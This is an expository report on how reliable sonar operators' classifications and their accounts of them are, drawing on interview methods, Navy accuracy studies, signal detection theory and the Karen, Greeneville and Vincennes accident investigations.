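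A designer working from the second column would think the varying rate was a much stronger cue than it was, and would probably build the alert. The designer would also miss the most useful fact in the first column, that the evidence fit a merchant ship for 17 minutes. An aid for that situation should keep both candidates open, whereas the second column suggests that the operator only needed prompting.

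Researchers can tell whether the operator was right only for contacts with ground truth, but these contacts are also the most open to hindsight. The best solution is to record the operator's label, confidence and main reasons before anyone learns the answer. If it is too late for that, the interviewer should at least ask when and how the operator found out, and look for a log entry made before then.

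Other people's accounts can have a similar effect. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) review experiments in which misleading information after an event damaged people's reports of it. In their example, a man who saw a hammer later remembers a screwdriver. Psychologists disagree about whether the original memory has changed. Replaying a recording might bring the memory back if it survives, but can only show that the man is wrong if it has changed.

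Schacter (1999), in *The Seven Sins of Memory*, counts this suggestibility among three kinds of memory distortion, along with bias and misattribution. In misattribution, a person remembers something but connects it with the wrong source. For example, a submarine sonar operator might hear the supervisor mention a winch after the watch and later remember hearing the winch itself. Sonar teams routinely discuss difficult contacts, so researchers should interview the members separately and, if possible, before the team has settled on a common version.

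### What experts leave out

The psychologist Karl Duncker wrote that "a protocol is relatively reliable only for what it positively contains," a remark Ericsson and Simon quote with approval. If an operator's account omits a cue, the operator may not have used it, or may have used it without mentioning it.

People can use a rule correctly and still leave out part of it when they describe it. Ericsson and Simon describe experiments from 1932 in which people learned to recognise examples of a concept. Between 20% and 25% of the successful learners then gave a faulty description of the concept, usually one that was too broad. The invented rule that a varying propeller rate means a fishing vessel is also too broad, because it covers merchant ships that are slowing down.

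In the 1970s, a researcher named Wilson measured how much gets lost in this way. People learning a concept wrote down their rule and sorted a set of test items. A week later, they sorted the items again using only what they had written. Their new sorts matched the sorts of strangers who had read the same rules more closely than they matched their own original sorts. The written rules left out something that people knew when they wrote them, although all the sorts were fairly similar. A design team could run the same test by giving an operator's written rules to another operator, or to the same one after a month, and comparing the labels on a set of recordings.

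Richard Clark, Maura Sullivan and colleagues found the same difficulty among surgeons, who left out many of the actions and most of the decisions when teaching a procedure. The researchers compared what the surgeons said with a fuller list of steps, which they compiled by interviewing several experts. Structured interviews recovered some of what was missing. Surgeons' accounts are probably more complete than sonar operators' would be, because an operation has a fairly fixed order, an observer can see most of the actions, and other surgeons can point out a missing step. Much of a sonar classification happens in the operator's head, and there is no complete list of steps to compare it with. The surgical work is good evidence that sonar operators will omit decisions, but the proportion could be quite different.

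The usual remedy for omissions is to interview more people. In a 1994 study of eliciting procedural knowledge, Chao and Salvendy found that additional experts filled gaps, but each contributed less than the one before. This is consistent with the Nottingham experiments, in which each geology student supplied about 30% of the group's knowledge. Additional operators will help most if they differ in training and in the waters they know, because operators who all learned the same routine and no longer notice a step may all omit it.

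The selection of interviewees also leaves gaps in what designers learn. Klein and MacGregor note that people who dislike talking may avoid a long interview even if they are the most skilled, and that senior experts may be too busy to take part. They also warn that rank and years of service are imperfect guides to ability. A project that relies on volunteers may therefore collect the methods of the most talkative operators rather than the most skilled.

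Some omissions are deliberate. Hoffman observes that much of what practitioners know but never write down involves breaking the rules they are supposed to follow. An operator who routinely skips a required check has a good reason to leave that out of a recorded interview, especially if a superior will read it. Promising anonymity might reduce omissions of this kind, which better memory techniques will not address.

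Pressing people to explain a judgment can produce an inaccurate explanation. Ericsson and Simon describe a boy who could tell from patterns on a display whether he was about to win a game of chance. When the experimenters asked how the winning and losing patterns differed, he said he did not know. They insisted, and he gave a description that did not match the patterns. If an operator says "I just knew", the interviewer should record that answer and perhaps try a comparison task with recordings. Repeatedly asking for the cue is likely to produce one whether or not it was there.

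### Why a repeatable story need not be true

Researchers can check the reliability of a CDM study by interviewing the same person again after some months and comparing the decision points. If the operator names different cues each time, at least one version is incomplete or wrong. Researchers can also have two analysts code a transcript separately and see how often they agree. If the analysts find different decisions, a designer cannot rely on either list.

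Agreement between an expert's two interviews is harder to interpret than disagreement. By the end of a critical decision method (CDM) interview, the expert has rehearsed one version of the incident several times. In the second interview, the expert may remember the first interview better than the incident, so the two accounts could match even if both are wrong. An operator whose memory changed when the contact's identity became known could repeat the altered version for years.

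Agreement between different people has the same limitation. In many experiments reviewed by Nisbett and Wilson, Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present. The participants persistently denied that the other witnesses had influenced them. The researchers also described the experiments to outsiders, who predicted that other witnesses would make no difference. The participants and outsiders agreed because they shared a mistaken belief about behaviour.

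If ten sonar operators from the same school say that they always listen to the propeller before reading the narrowband display, they may be describing what they do or repeating what their instructors taught them to say. Tracking their eye movements for an afternoon could show which.

Agreement between analysts, such as the coders in the Israeli officers' study, is even weaker evidence that a report is accurate, because both analysts read the same words and would agree on the code for a false report too.

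Researchers could also use the comparison of operators with and without a warning about trawlers to test the operators' accounts, if they ran it in a simulator and varied whether the recording contained an uneven beat. They could estimate from the labels how much the warning and the beat each influenced the group. Interviews on the same day and three months later would show whether operators described those influences correctly and whether their accounts stayed the same. The results would apply to groups, not to individuals, because no one can hear the same recording for the first time both with and without a warning. Even so, a study of a few dozen operators would probably provide better evidence about sonar interviews than any of the student experiments.

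### Interviews run or coded by language models

With a language model, researchers can give every operator the same questions, at any hour, and code hundreds of transcripts by the same scheme. This should remove some of the variation that comes from interviewers' habits and tiredness. It would also be more practical to interview operators within hours of a difficult contact, which could reduce forgetting more than any improvement in the questions.

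But a more consistent process does not make the operator's memory more accurate, and the models may introduce errors. They are trained on human writing, which is full of the general beliefs that Nisbett and Wilson thought people use to explain themselves. A model that summarises "the revs wouldn't settle" as "the operator recognised the varying rate of a fishing vessel" has made the same unsupported inference as the analyst in the invented interview. The operator may well approve the summary because it is plausible. Two copies of the same model would also be likely to make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people with different backgrounds.

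Designers can test a model's interviewing with the simulator experiment, where they control the briefing and the sounds. They should count how many real influences the model's interviews recover, how many false ones they add, and how often the model mentions a cue before the operator does. Human interviewers should take the same test. To test how a model codes transcripts, researchers can insert some in which the operator gives no reason for a label and check whether the model leaves the reason blank.

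## Operators' judgements scored against known answers

An operator can remember exactly how they classified a contact and still have used a bad method. To find out whether a method works, researchers have to play operators contacts whose identity the researchers know and count how often the operators are right.

Navies seldom publish such scores. The most detailed public results come from a US Navy research programme that ran from 1967 to 1974, but the Navy classified the five technical reports and released only a summary. Where no scores exist, designers can at least ask whether people tend to develop reliable judgement in that kind of job.

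### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman studied systematic errors in judgement, and Gary Klein studied experts who seemed to judge well. They spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded that an expert's quick judgement deserves trust only if the situation offers regular cues to what is going on and the expert has had a proper chance to learn them, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

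Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, and the commander soon finds out whether it did. Picking shares fails the first condition, because a share's price would already reflect any public sign of how it will perform. Imperfect signs can be enough. Poker is full of uncertainty, but good players still learn which bets are favourable.

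Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he infected them. A submarine's sonar operator could be misled in a milder way. If the operator calls a contact a trawler and the captain steers well clear without incident, the operator may take this as a sign that the label was right, even though the outcome would have been the same if the contact had been a cargo ship.

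In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau compared occupations in a similar way. Livestock judges, test pilots, grain inspectors and photo interpreters did well, while stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did poorly despite their experience. The successful groups tended to have predictable outcomes, good feedback and material that didn't change while they examined it. Sonar has something in common with both photo interpretation and intelligence analysis, because an operator reads patterns on a display but also has to guess what a vessel is doing when it may be trying to hide.

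Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were good at some of their tasks and bad at others. Kahneman and Klein think this is normal. They add that people cannot reliably tell which kind of task they are doing, so a confident expert may be working outside the part of the job they have learned.

### Which sonar judgements get feedback

So a designer should ask about each classification task separately. The entries below are estimates based on how the tasks work, and nobody has measured them.

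| Judgement | Are the cues regular? | Does the operator learn the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting shaft turns from a clear beat | Yes, the shaft produces them | Often, by repeating the count or using DEMON |
| Recognising a merchant ship near a busy coast | Mostly | Sometimes, from a radio broadcast or a look through the periscope |
| Telling a fishing vessel from a merchant ship that is slowing down | Partly, because the sounds overlap | Seldom |
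| Recognising a foreign submarine | Partly, because its builders made it quiet | Almost never |

In *Research on Factors Influencing the Interpretation of Sonar Signals*, the public summary of the Navy programme, Mackie (1974) warned that operators who received no feedback might assume a wrong label was right, which could reinforce their mistakes.

Long experience with common contacts may also fail to prepare operators for rare ones. People who shoot for a living, for example, hear muzzle blasts constantly, but they hear the crack of a passing bullet only when someone fires at them. *Experience Does Not Equal Expertise in Recognizing Infrequent Incoming Gunfire* speculates, from a pattern in brain recordings, that such listeners may therefore hear every shot as just a gunshot, whether or not it includes the crack. If so, a sonar operator with thousands of hours of listening to merchant ships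 could be no better than a beginner at hearing what is unusual about a submarine.

Missing feedback also makes it hard to choose whom to interview. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking colleagues to name them. Firefighters can say that a blaze would have spread less if a certain captain had been there, because they saw how far it spread. Sonar operators who never learn whether their judgements were correct can only say which colleagues sound convincing or tend to agree with the supervisor.

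### How often operators were right

In one of the Navy studies, a computer played recordings to experienced submarine sonar personnel during a day of refresher training. They classified each contact four times, with more help each time.

| Stage | Correct |
|---|---:|
| After hearing 10 seconds | 39% |
| After listening for as long as they liked, up to five minutes | 44% |
| After judging eight standard clues one by one and counting the beat | 49% |
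| After seeing the correct clues and beat count | 57% |

Operators were least accurate in their quick first impressions, which recognition-based theories of expertise emphasize. Their accuracy improved when they worked through the clues and when they were told which clues were actually present, so some of their errors came from mishearing. But even with the correct clues, they were wrong 43% of the time. Mackie attributes some of these remaining errors to faulty reasoning from clues to vessel types. Others may have been unavoidable, because threatening and harmless vessels can produce overlapping sounds.

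The stages always came in the same order, so extra time with each recording could explain some of the improvement. The percentages are a poor guide to how accurate operators are today, because the participants used early-1970s equipment and were senior petty officers who mostly did not consider themselves experts in classification. The gap between hearing the clues and naming the vessel is more likely to have lasted.

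Novices showed the same gap. After 15 hours of training and testing, including only three on recognising clues, they correctly judged whether a clue was present 76% of the time. The experienced group scored between 68% and 92%, depending on the clue. But the novices' classification was only about 10 percentage points better than chance, or 19 points for those who had also learned a set procedure for identifying a vessel type from clues. A designer who asks experts which clues they listen for may be collecting the part of the skill that a beginner can learn in a few hours.

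Another of the studies tested whether expectations change what operators hear. Experienced sonarmen listened to recordings and reported the clues in them. Before each recording, the researchers suggested what the target was, and half of these suggestions were false but plausible. The suggestions affected which clues the men reported, and the clues tended to match stereotypes of the suggested vessel. So a warning about trawlers may change what an operator hears as well as how he labels it. The researchers tested only sound, though Mackie expected the same problem with displays.

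Mackie also found very large differences between individual submarine operators. Those with more time at sea tended to do better, but the link was far from perfect. He recommended testing every operator, supervisor and instructor at least once a year, and making promotion depend partly on the score. As far as he knew, the Navy had done neither by 1974. Such a test would still be a good way to choose people for interviews.

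### Sensitivity and threshold

Percentage correct does not separate an operator's sensitivity from their threshold. When operators judge whether each contact is a submarine, sensitivity is how well they can tell submarines from other contacts, and the threshold is how much evidence they want before reporting a submarine. A "hit" is a submarine that the operator reports, and a "false alarm" is another contact that the operator reports as a submarine.

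Psychologists usually measure sensitivity with a number called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It gives 0.84 for 80% and −1.28 for 10%, so an operator with 80% hits and 10% false alarms has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. The formula assumes that evidence from submarines and evidence from other contacts each follow a bell curve, and that the two curves are equally wide.

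| Operator | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| B | 90% | 20% | 2.1 |
| C | 80% | 30% | 1.4 |

A and B are equally good at telling submarines from other contacts, but B reports on weaker evidence. If A misses too many submarines, the supervisor can ask A to report doubtful contacts too. If B causes too many alerts, someone can check B's reports before they go further. C is less able to tell submarines from other contacts, and so needs more training or a clearer display. Asking C to be more cautious would reduce the false alarms but also the hits.

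Which threshold is better depends on how common submarines are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Out of 1,000 contacts that include 50 submarines, A would report 40 submarines and 95 other contacts, while B would report 45 submarines and 190 other contacts. B's five extra submarines are worth its 95 extra false alarms only if missing a submarine is at least 19 times as bad as raising a false alarm. An operator may have an opinion about that, but the command should decide.

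Designers also have to set a threshold for a machine. Automatic systems that look for mines on the seabed often have a low threshold, so they flag many harmless objects. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, an experiment with novices, recommends studying whether it helps to tell people what share of the alarms are correct. In the example above, that share is 30% for A and 19% for B, probably lower than most people would guess from hit rates of 80% and 90%.

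### What operators thought a false contact would cost

Wylie and Mackie (1972), in *Active Sonar Target Detection and Reporting*, combined a survey about thresholds with an experiment. For the survey, 99 officers and 119 sonar operators from 20 destroyers ranked 17 peacetime, exercise and wartime situations. They largely agreed about where missing a submarine would be worst, but not about false contacts. 55% considered wartime false contacts the most serious kind, 28% considered them the least serious, and the other 17% followed no pattern. Two operators could therefore give a designer opposite answers about how cautious an aid should be.

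Some of the operators' caution came from how officers on the bridge responded to reports. One chief sonar technician complained that, outside exercises, officers would respond to a contact with remarks like "turn your gain down, and it will go away". Operators in that position learn to report only when they are very sure. If an interviewer asks about their normal practice, the reporting threshold they describe will partly reflect how much trouble a report causes.

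In the experiment, 18 operators watched sequences of six pings on a copy of their usual display and reported any contacts. The researchers had added faint simulated targets to 48 of the 72 sequences. Half of the targets appeared on the part of the display for pings that sweep through a range of frequencies, and half on the part for single-frequency pings. The first session was an ordinary civilian experiment. A week later, the men saw the same material again, but beforehand a Navy commander in uniform told them that the first session had been a warm-up and that they would now see recent data important to tactics against Soviet submarines.

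| Ping and session | Correct reports, out of 432 | False reports | d′ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Swept, ordinary session | 126 | 87 | 1.09 |
| Swept, after the commander's talk | 121 | 43 | 1.47 |
| Single frequency, ordinary session | 164 | 284 | 0.69 |
| Single frequency, after the commander's talk | 198 | 195 | 1.13 |

False reports fell, but correct reports hardly changed for one kind of ping and rose for the other. If the talk had only made the men more cautious, correct reports should have fallen noticeably too. Sensitivity therefore seems to have improved, which suggests that a bored operator is worse at the task as well as less willing to report.

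The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. Everyone heard the talk before the second session, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Wylie and Mackie thought this unlikely, because the men were already experienced and never learned their scores. The d′ values also depend on how many chances each man had to make a false report, which nobody can count on a continuous display. The researchers assumed 100 for each kind of ping. If the true figure were 200, the improvement for swept pings would be about 18% instead of 35%.

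The more confident the men said they were in a contact, the more likely it was to be a real target. For swept pings in the ordinary session, 74% of the contacts they rated "good" were real targets, compared with 58% of those rated "fair" and 48% of those rated "marginal". This is more encouraging than Kahneman and Klein's general warning about confidence, though judging whether an echo is present may be easier than judging what made it. In the survey, 83% of respondents thought the sonar operators' confidence would be very useful to the bridge in wartime, but 68% thought the bridge could not judge it accurately.

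The operators' views on false contacts also seemed to match their behaviour. Among the ten with at least a year's experience on this sonar, those who ranked wartime false contacts as more serious made fewer false reports, with a correlation of −0.92. Much of that correlation comes from one man who apparently didn't mind false alarms, but the result still slightly supports asking operators about their thresholds.

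These results concern detection. The false reports in the experiment came from random noise, whereas most false contacts at sea are echoes from real objects. Telling those objects apart from submarines is classification, which Wylie and Mackie considered a much bigger problem than detection.

### When experts differ, or fail to

In *Displaying Uncertainty*, Prouty (2007) asked ten commanding or executive officers, ten department heads and ten fire control technicians to estimate the range to a contact in the same four simulated scenarios. The three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. However, a comparison of two groups of ten will miss even a fairly large difference more often than not, so the groups may not be equally good. The result may also not carry over from range estimation to classification. It does not support choosing people by job title instead of scoring their judgements,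 or interviewing only the most senior people.

Experts can also disagree when no one can tell who is right. Martin and Osswald (2018), in *Generalized proportional conflict redistribution rule applied to Sonar imagery*, had three experts label 42 sonar images of the seabed as rock, cobble, sand, silt, ripples, shadow or something else, and say how sure they were. The researchers cut the images into small tiles and scored how much the labels conflicted, with 0 meaning no conflict. Labels the experts were sure about counted more towards the score.

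The three experts' labels together had a conflict score of 0.22 (not a percentage of tiles). Combining each expert's labels with copies of the same labels gave much lower scores, 0.04 to 0.05, which arise because one tile can contain two kinds of sediment. Most of the conflict was therefore real disagreement between the experts.

Martin and Osswald then tried several mathematical rules for merging the three opinions. The choice of rule changed the final label on fewer than 1% of the tiles, and they could not tell which rule was best because nobody knew what was on the seabed. They could rank such rules by accuracy on radar recordings of ten model aircraft, because they knew which aircraft each recording showed. Averaging more operators' opinions about unconfirmed contacts will produce a tidier answer but can't show whether it is correct.

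### People and machines on the same material

Kahneman and Klein describe a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human judgement with a formula or other mechanical method. The mechanical method did better in 63 studies, people did better in eight, and neither did better in 65. A formula does better than people when cues are weak, because it can find slight regularities and apply them consistently, and when cues are almost perfect, because people sometimes stop paying attention.

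As late as 2014, Brock and colleagues wrote that human operators tended to be reliably better than automatic methods at classifying underwater sounds. But novices could also tell target echoes from others, so the advantage came at least partly from ordinary hearing, and interviews with experts would not have told engineers how to copy it. Classifiers have since improved greatly, so that comparison is no longer a reason to prefer people.

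A more recent study, *Trust, Interruption, and Workload in Multi-AUV Control*, had 95 people classify images while they monitored several underwater drones. Interruptions temporarily worsened their performance, and they were more accurate in silence than with audio alerts. A machine-learning classifier's predictions corresponded with people's faster and more accurate responses, which the researchers took as support for using the classifier in an aid. But if this means that the same images are easy for both people and the classifier, the aid would help least with the images on which people most need help. Designers should therefore compare operators and the classifier on each type of contact, and check in particular whether the classifier is right when the operator is wrong.

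### Fitting a model to an operator

Policy capturing is a way to find out which cues a person relies on without asking them. The researcher collects the person's judgements on many cases and fits a simple formula that predicts those judgements from the cues.

In an invented example, an operator hears 40 recordings and rates from 0 to 100 how likely each is to be a fishing vessel. Half of them have a varying propeller beat, half have winch noise, and before half of them the researcher mentions trawlers in the area. Every combination of the three occurs equally often. The formula that best fits the ratings is:

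Rating = 15 + 20 (if the beat varies) + 25 (if there is winch noise) + 30 (if trawlers were mentioned)

The researcher also asks the operator to divide 100% among the cues according to their importance.

| Cue | Share the operator gives | Share in the formula |
|---|---:|---:|
| Varying beat | 50% | 27% |
| Winch noise | 40% | 33% |
| Mention of trawlers | 10% | 40% |

A designer would concentrate on the beat if guided by the operator's answer, but on the briefing if guided by the formula. This result depends on the even mix of cues. On real voyages, crews are briefed about trawlers mostly where there are trawlers, so briefings and varying beats tend to occur together and the formula can't separate their effects.

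Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed comparisons of this kind in 1971 and concluded that people overestimate how much they use minor cues and underestimate how much they depend on a few major ones. Mackie similarly suspected that trained sonarmen taking a formal test would probably fall back on the standard clues they were supposed to use, whatever they did in practice.

Reilly and Doherty later obtained a more favourable result by asking people to pick out their own formula from a set of fitted formulas. Many succeeded, which would be very unlikely if they had no insight into their own judgement. The earlier failure may have come partly from the difficulty of turning a feeling about importance into a percentage. But someone can recognise their own formula from one unusual feature without understanding the rest of it.

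A sonar researcher could fit a formula to each of ten operators' judgements, then ask each operator to pick out their own. Operators who succeed probably have something useful to say about cues. If an operator fails, the designer should rely more on their labels than on their explanations, since they may still classify well.

### When the model beats the operator

Once researchers have a formula that imitates an operator, they can use it in the operator's place, and it may be more accurate. Lewis Goldberg reported in 1970 that formulas fitted to clinical psychologists' diagnoses were, on average, slightly more accurate than the psychologists. The formula applies the expert's general approach without the variation caused by tiredness, distraction and mood.

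A standard equation in this field shows when to expect this. If the operator knows nothing useful beyond the cues in the formula, then:

Operator's accuracy = match × predictability × consistency

Each term is a correlation, with a maximum of 1. "Match" is how closely the operator's weights agree with the best possible ones. "Predictability" is how well the cues can reveal the vessel's identity at all. "Consistency" is how closely the operator sticks to their own formula. The formula is perfectly consistent, so its accuracy is just match × predictability. These are invented cases:

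| Case | Match | Predictability | Consistency | Operator's accuracy | Formula's accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Good weights | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Poor weights | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Weights that point the wrong way | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

The formula is clearly better than the operator when its weights are good, but only slightly better, and still bad, when they are poor. With poor weights, the software also repeats the operator's mistakes consistently. If the operator has a rule backwards, applying it more consistently makes the judgements worse.

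An operator may also notice something the formula leaves out, such as a faint sound that nobody coded as a cue. In the first case, this extra knowledge would have to add about 0.22 to the operator's accuracy to make up for the inconsistency. That is a lot, but an experienced listener could achieve it when only three cues are coded.

Without ground truth, a researcher can measure an operator's consistency but not match or predictability. The researcher therefore can't tell which row of the table applies, and an operator with poor weights may look just as consistent as one with good weights. When ground truth is available, engineers have less reason to imitate the operator because they can fit a formula to the vessels' real identities instead. This is increasingly practical for merchant ships, but for foreign submarines, engineers may have little to learn from except operators' own labels.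 Exercises with friendly submarines can supply some known answers, although an operator who scores well on a familiar boat may not score well on one they have never heard.

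## Accident investigations and observation of routine work

A test with recordings can show how well one operator classifies a sound when there is time to listen. At sea, a team shares the work and may have dozens of contacts at once. After an accident, investigators can compare what the team remembers with logs, radar tracks and recorded sonar data. Researchers can also watch teams work in a simulator, which avoids relying on the operators' memories.

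### The trawler *Karen*

On 15 April 2015, the submarine whose crew misclassified the *Karen* was travelling south through the Irish Sea, too deep to use its periscope. At 15:56, the sonar operators found a new contact that the noise of other vessels had hidden. They assessed its shaft speed, propeller and general sound. The command team decided it was a small merchant ship, mainly because the operators heard no trawl noise, the sound of nets and cables moving through the water or along the seabed. Nine minutes later, the submarine caught the *Karen*'s gear and dragged the trawler backwards at about 7 knots until a cable snapped.

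The command team believed that most of the vessels around them were merchant ships. An interviewer could have recorded that belief but not checked it. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Report on the investigation of the collision between the stern trawler Karen* (2016) compared it with the positions that ships broadcast by radio, which showed 40 fishing vessels and seven merchant ships in the area in the half hour before the collision. A separate system for monitoring fishing showed another 21 fishing vessels.

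With these counts, the absence of trawl noise could prove little. Even if the operators could hear trawl noise from 80% of the 40 fishing vessels, which is generous in such noisy water, they would hear none from the other eight or from the seven merchant ships. A contact without trawl noise would therefore still be slightly more likely to be a fishing vessel. The rule would not have worked well in the Irish Sea that afternoon, though it might in a shipping lane with few trawlers.

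The crew heard the collision. The chief petty officer in charge of sonar reported an unusual noise, and the command team attributed it to a tile coming off the hull. The Navy later analysed the submarine's recordings and could hear the *Karen*'s propeller stop and the cable snap. The commanding officer realised what had happened only at 19:00, when a message arrived from shore. An interviewer who asked the crew before then about a difficult incident from that afternoon would not have heard about this one. The trawler's skipper later called his memory of it "very vivid", according to The Irish Times' *Skipper's terrifying experience of being towed by submarine*.

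The investigators knew much less about what the operators were thinking, because the Navy refused them access to the crew. They still concluded that the command team "wanted the surface contacts to be merchant vessels", since merchant ships posed no danger to a submarine at that depth. The Navy's own review suggests a simpler explanation, that training had probably led sonar teams to expect trawl noise from every vessel that was fishing. The difference matters to a designer because a display of how often trawlers make no audible trawl noise might correct a false expectation, but it would do less for a team that was ignoring evidence it disliked. Interviews with the operators might have shown which explanation was right.

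Hindsight also affects the report's judgement of the crew. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch thought it would have been "readily apparent" that most contacts were fishing vessels if the team had used the radio broadcasts and knowledge of fishing patterns, and it called the team's assessment "not credible". But a deep submarine cannot receive those broadcasts, and the investigators were looking at a map with every vessel labelled. Their criticism of the planning is stronger, because broadcasts from one and two days earlier showed similar traffic and the submarine's headquarters could have consulted them.

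An earlier accident is further evidence against the rule. In 1990, HMS *Trenchant* caught the gear of the trawler *Antares* off the Scottish island of Arran, and four fishermen died. The team there also heard no trawl noise and assumed the vessel was not fishing. Two crews made the same mistake almost 25 years apart, which suggests that the rule is faulty, not just one team's use of it.

### The *Greeneville*

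On 9 February 2001, the US Navy submarine *Greeneville* surfaced at speed off Hawaii as a demonstration for civilian guests. It struck and sank the *Ehime Maru*, a Japanese training ship for fisheries students, killing nine people. The submarine's sonar had first detected the ship 71 minutes earlier. The main failures were in working out where the ship was and telling the right people, although the crew also never established what kind of vessel it was.

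*Court of Inquiry into the Circumstances Surrounding the Collision Between USS Greeneville* (Nathman, Sullivan and colleagues, 2001) drew on a second-by-second log of the submarine's movements and sonar data, a resource that few interviewers have. Four groups independently reconstructed the two vessels' tracks from it, and their results were virtually identical. The log also contained the settings that the fire control technician had entered while estimating the other vessel's course, speed and range. The table combines the inquiry's figures with later ones from the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Marine Accident Brief*.

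| Time | Technician's estimate of range (yards) | Actual range (yards) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 13:14 | 15,000 | about 15,000 |
| 13:25 | 14,000 | about 10,000 |
| 13:31 | 14,000 | about 6,000 |
| 13:38 | 4,000 | 2,510 |
| 13:40 | 3,000 | 2,236 |

At first, the technician estimated that the ship was moving away when it was approaching. By 13:38, he had corrected this, and his display indicated that the new estimate fitted the sonar data. The captain's orders required him to report any contact within 4,000 yards. He did not report the ship, and later said he had failed to notice the range in the rush to finish his work.

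The technician also told investigators that, just before the submarine surfaced, he had changed the range to 9,000 yards because the captain had looked through the periscope and reported no ships nearby. The log shows that he made the change after the collision.

The two versions call for different aids. If the technician replaced a good estimate with a bad one because he trusted the captain, a designer might have the system show the evidence against the change. If a roughly correct range was still on the screen when the submarine surfaced, the crew needed an alarm or an easier way to tell the captain. The log fits the second version better, but it cannot show what the technician believed. He may have dismissed the shorter range before the collision and changed the setting afterwards.

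Investigators could not settle some disagreements from the log. One sonar operator said he had told the supervisor that the ship's signal was getting stronger, which can mean that a vessel is approaching. The supervisor did not remember this. The data show that the signal grew stronger, but not whether anyone mentioned it. The sonar audio is also missing, because the crew had played recordings of marine life for the guests and forgotten to reset the recorder. As a result, nobody can play the ship's sound to other operators and ask how they would have classified it.

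The witnesses remembered some simple facts about the vessels correctly. According to the NTSB's *USS Greeneville/Ehime Maru Collision Update* (2001), the submarine spent about a minute and a half at periscope depth, as witnesses had said, and radar confirmed the speed and heading that the Japanese ship's master gave. The disputes were about who told whom and when someone changed a judgement, which is much closer to what a CDM interviewer wants to know.

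Witnesses at an inquiry also have more reason than research volunteers to protect themselves. The Navy disciplined several crew members, and the technician testified under immunity. The captain denied at the time that he had rushed, but indicated in a 2003 autobiography that he had hurried because the guests were due back. So the mistakes in this testimony don't reliably show how often operators are wrong in ordinary interviews.

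The NTSB calculated what would have happened if the submarine had held each of its last two courses for three minutes, as the captain's own orders required. The ship's bearing would have changed by about 50 degrees instead of 10, and the NTSB concluded that this would have alerted the crew. The three-minute rule existed before the accident, so it's fair to judge the captain by it. But only people who already knew where the ship was could do this calculation. The conclusion about the crew is also a guess, and the technician did not react even when his own screen showed the ship 4,000 yards away.

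People can also draw different lessons from the same accident. Fay and colleagues, who study displays, emphasize the failure of a screen that should have repeated the sonar data in the control room. The captain also thought that he would probably have avoided his mistakes if the screen had worked. The NTSB's *Collision between the U.S. Navy Submarine USS Greeneville and Japanese Motor Vessel* instead gives the probable cause as poor communication within the senior team and the captain's decision to order the emergency surfacing. A designer who read only Fay and colleagues' account might repair the screen without addressing the communication.

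### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes*, an AEGIS cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf because its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. All 290 people on board the airliner died. Crew members remembered the aircraft descending towards the ship, but the ship's recorded data showed it climbing. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, thought that crew members under stress had probably distorted the data unconsciously to fit the attack they expected.

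The tapes showed what the system recorded, but not which numbers each person looked at. Some later analysts have suggested that the system gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a distant US aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would then have seen the descent of the wrong aircraft. Interviews alone could hardly have uncovered this, because the crew apparently did not know the number had been reassigned. A clearer display of whether an aircraft is climbing might have helped if Fogarty was right, but if the later analysts are right, the system should not have reused the number.

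Fogarty's investigators knew the aircraft was an airliner and could replay the tapes as often as they liked. The crew had about seven minutes between the airliner's take-off and the missile launch, and were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Evidence that looks obvious on a tape may have been one of several conflicting reports the crew received. The accident prompted the research programme that produced Morrison and colleagues' air defence display.

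### Watching whole teams at work

Accident investigators see only work that went badly wrong. Roberts, Stanton and Fay studied more ordinary work in *Go Deeper, Go Deeper*. They recorded ten teams in a simulated submarine control room at the University of Southampton. One team consisted of serving Royal Navy submariners. The others were mainly students and graduate recruits from defence companies, who had a day of training. Each team secretly followed a warship in two scenarios of about 45 minutes, a quiet one with five contacts and a busy one with ten. The researchers transcribed the teams' conversations and counted the messages between each pair of roles.

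In the simulator, two sonar operators reported to a sonar controller, and two target motion analysts reported to an operations officer. The table gives the average number of messages each person sent.

| Role | Quiet scenario | Busy scenario |
|---|---:|---:|
| Operations officer | 167 | 199 |
| Sonar controller | 132 | 178 |
| Officer of the watch | 94 | 115 |
| Each target motion analyst | 45 | 60 |
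| Each sonar operator | 42 | 57 |

The total number of messages rose by 24% in the busy scenario. The sonar operators and the analysts relied on the controller and the operations officer to pass information between them, which Roberts and colleagues suggest could create a bottleneck. A sonar operator could tell an interviewer about sending a speed estimate to the controller, but would not know how many other messages the controller was handling or whether the analyst received the estimate.

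The researchers did not measure delays or lost messages, so the bottleneck is only a possibility, and one of their results is evidence against it. They calculated how often each person was on the shortest route between two others, and the sonar controller's score fell from 15.7 to 8.8 in the busy scenario. The controller was sending more messages but had become less essential as a go-between. Timing how long a classification took to reach the officer of the watch would be a better test.

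The officer of the watch also exchanged more messages with the sonar controller than with the operations officer, whose job was to assemble the tactical picture. Roberts and colleagues think the officer wanted to be sure the warship was still within sonar range. In an earlier Southampton study of a submarine returning to periscope depth, the focus was on the analysts' solutions instead. An interview about one kind of mission could therefore mislead a designer about who needs sonar information in another.

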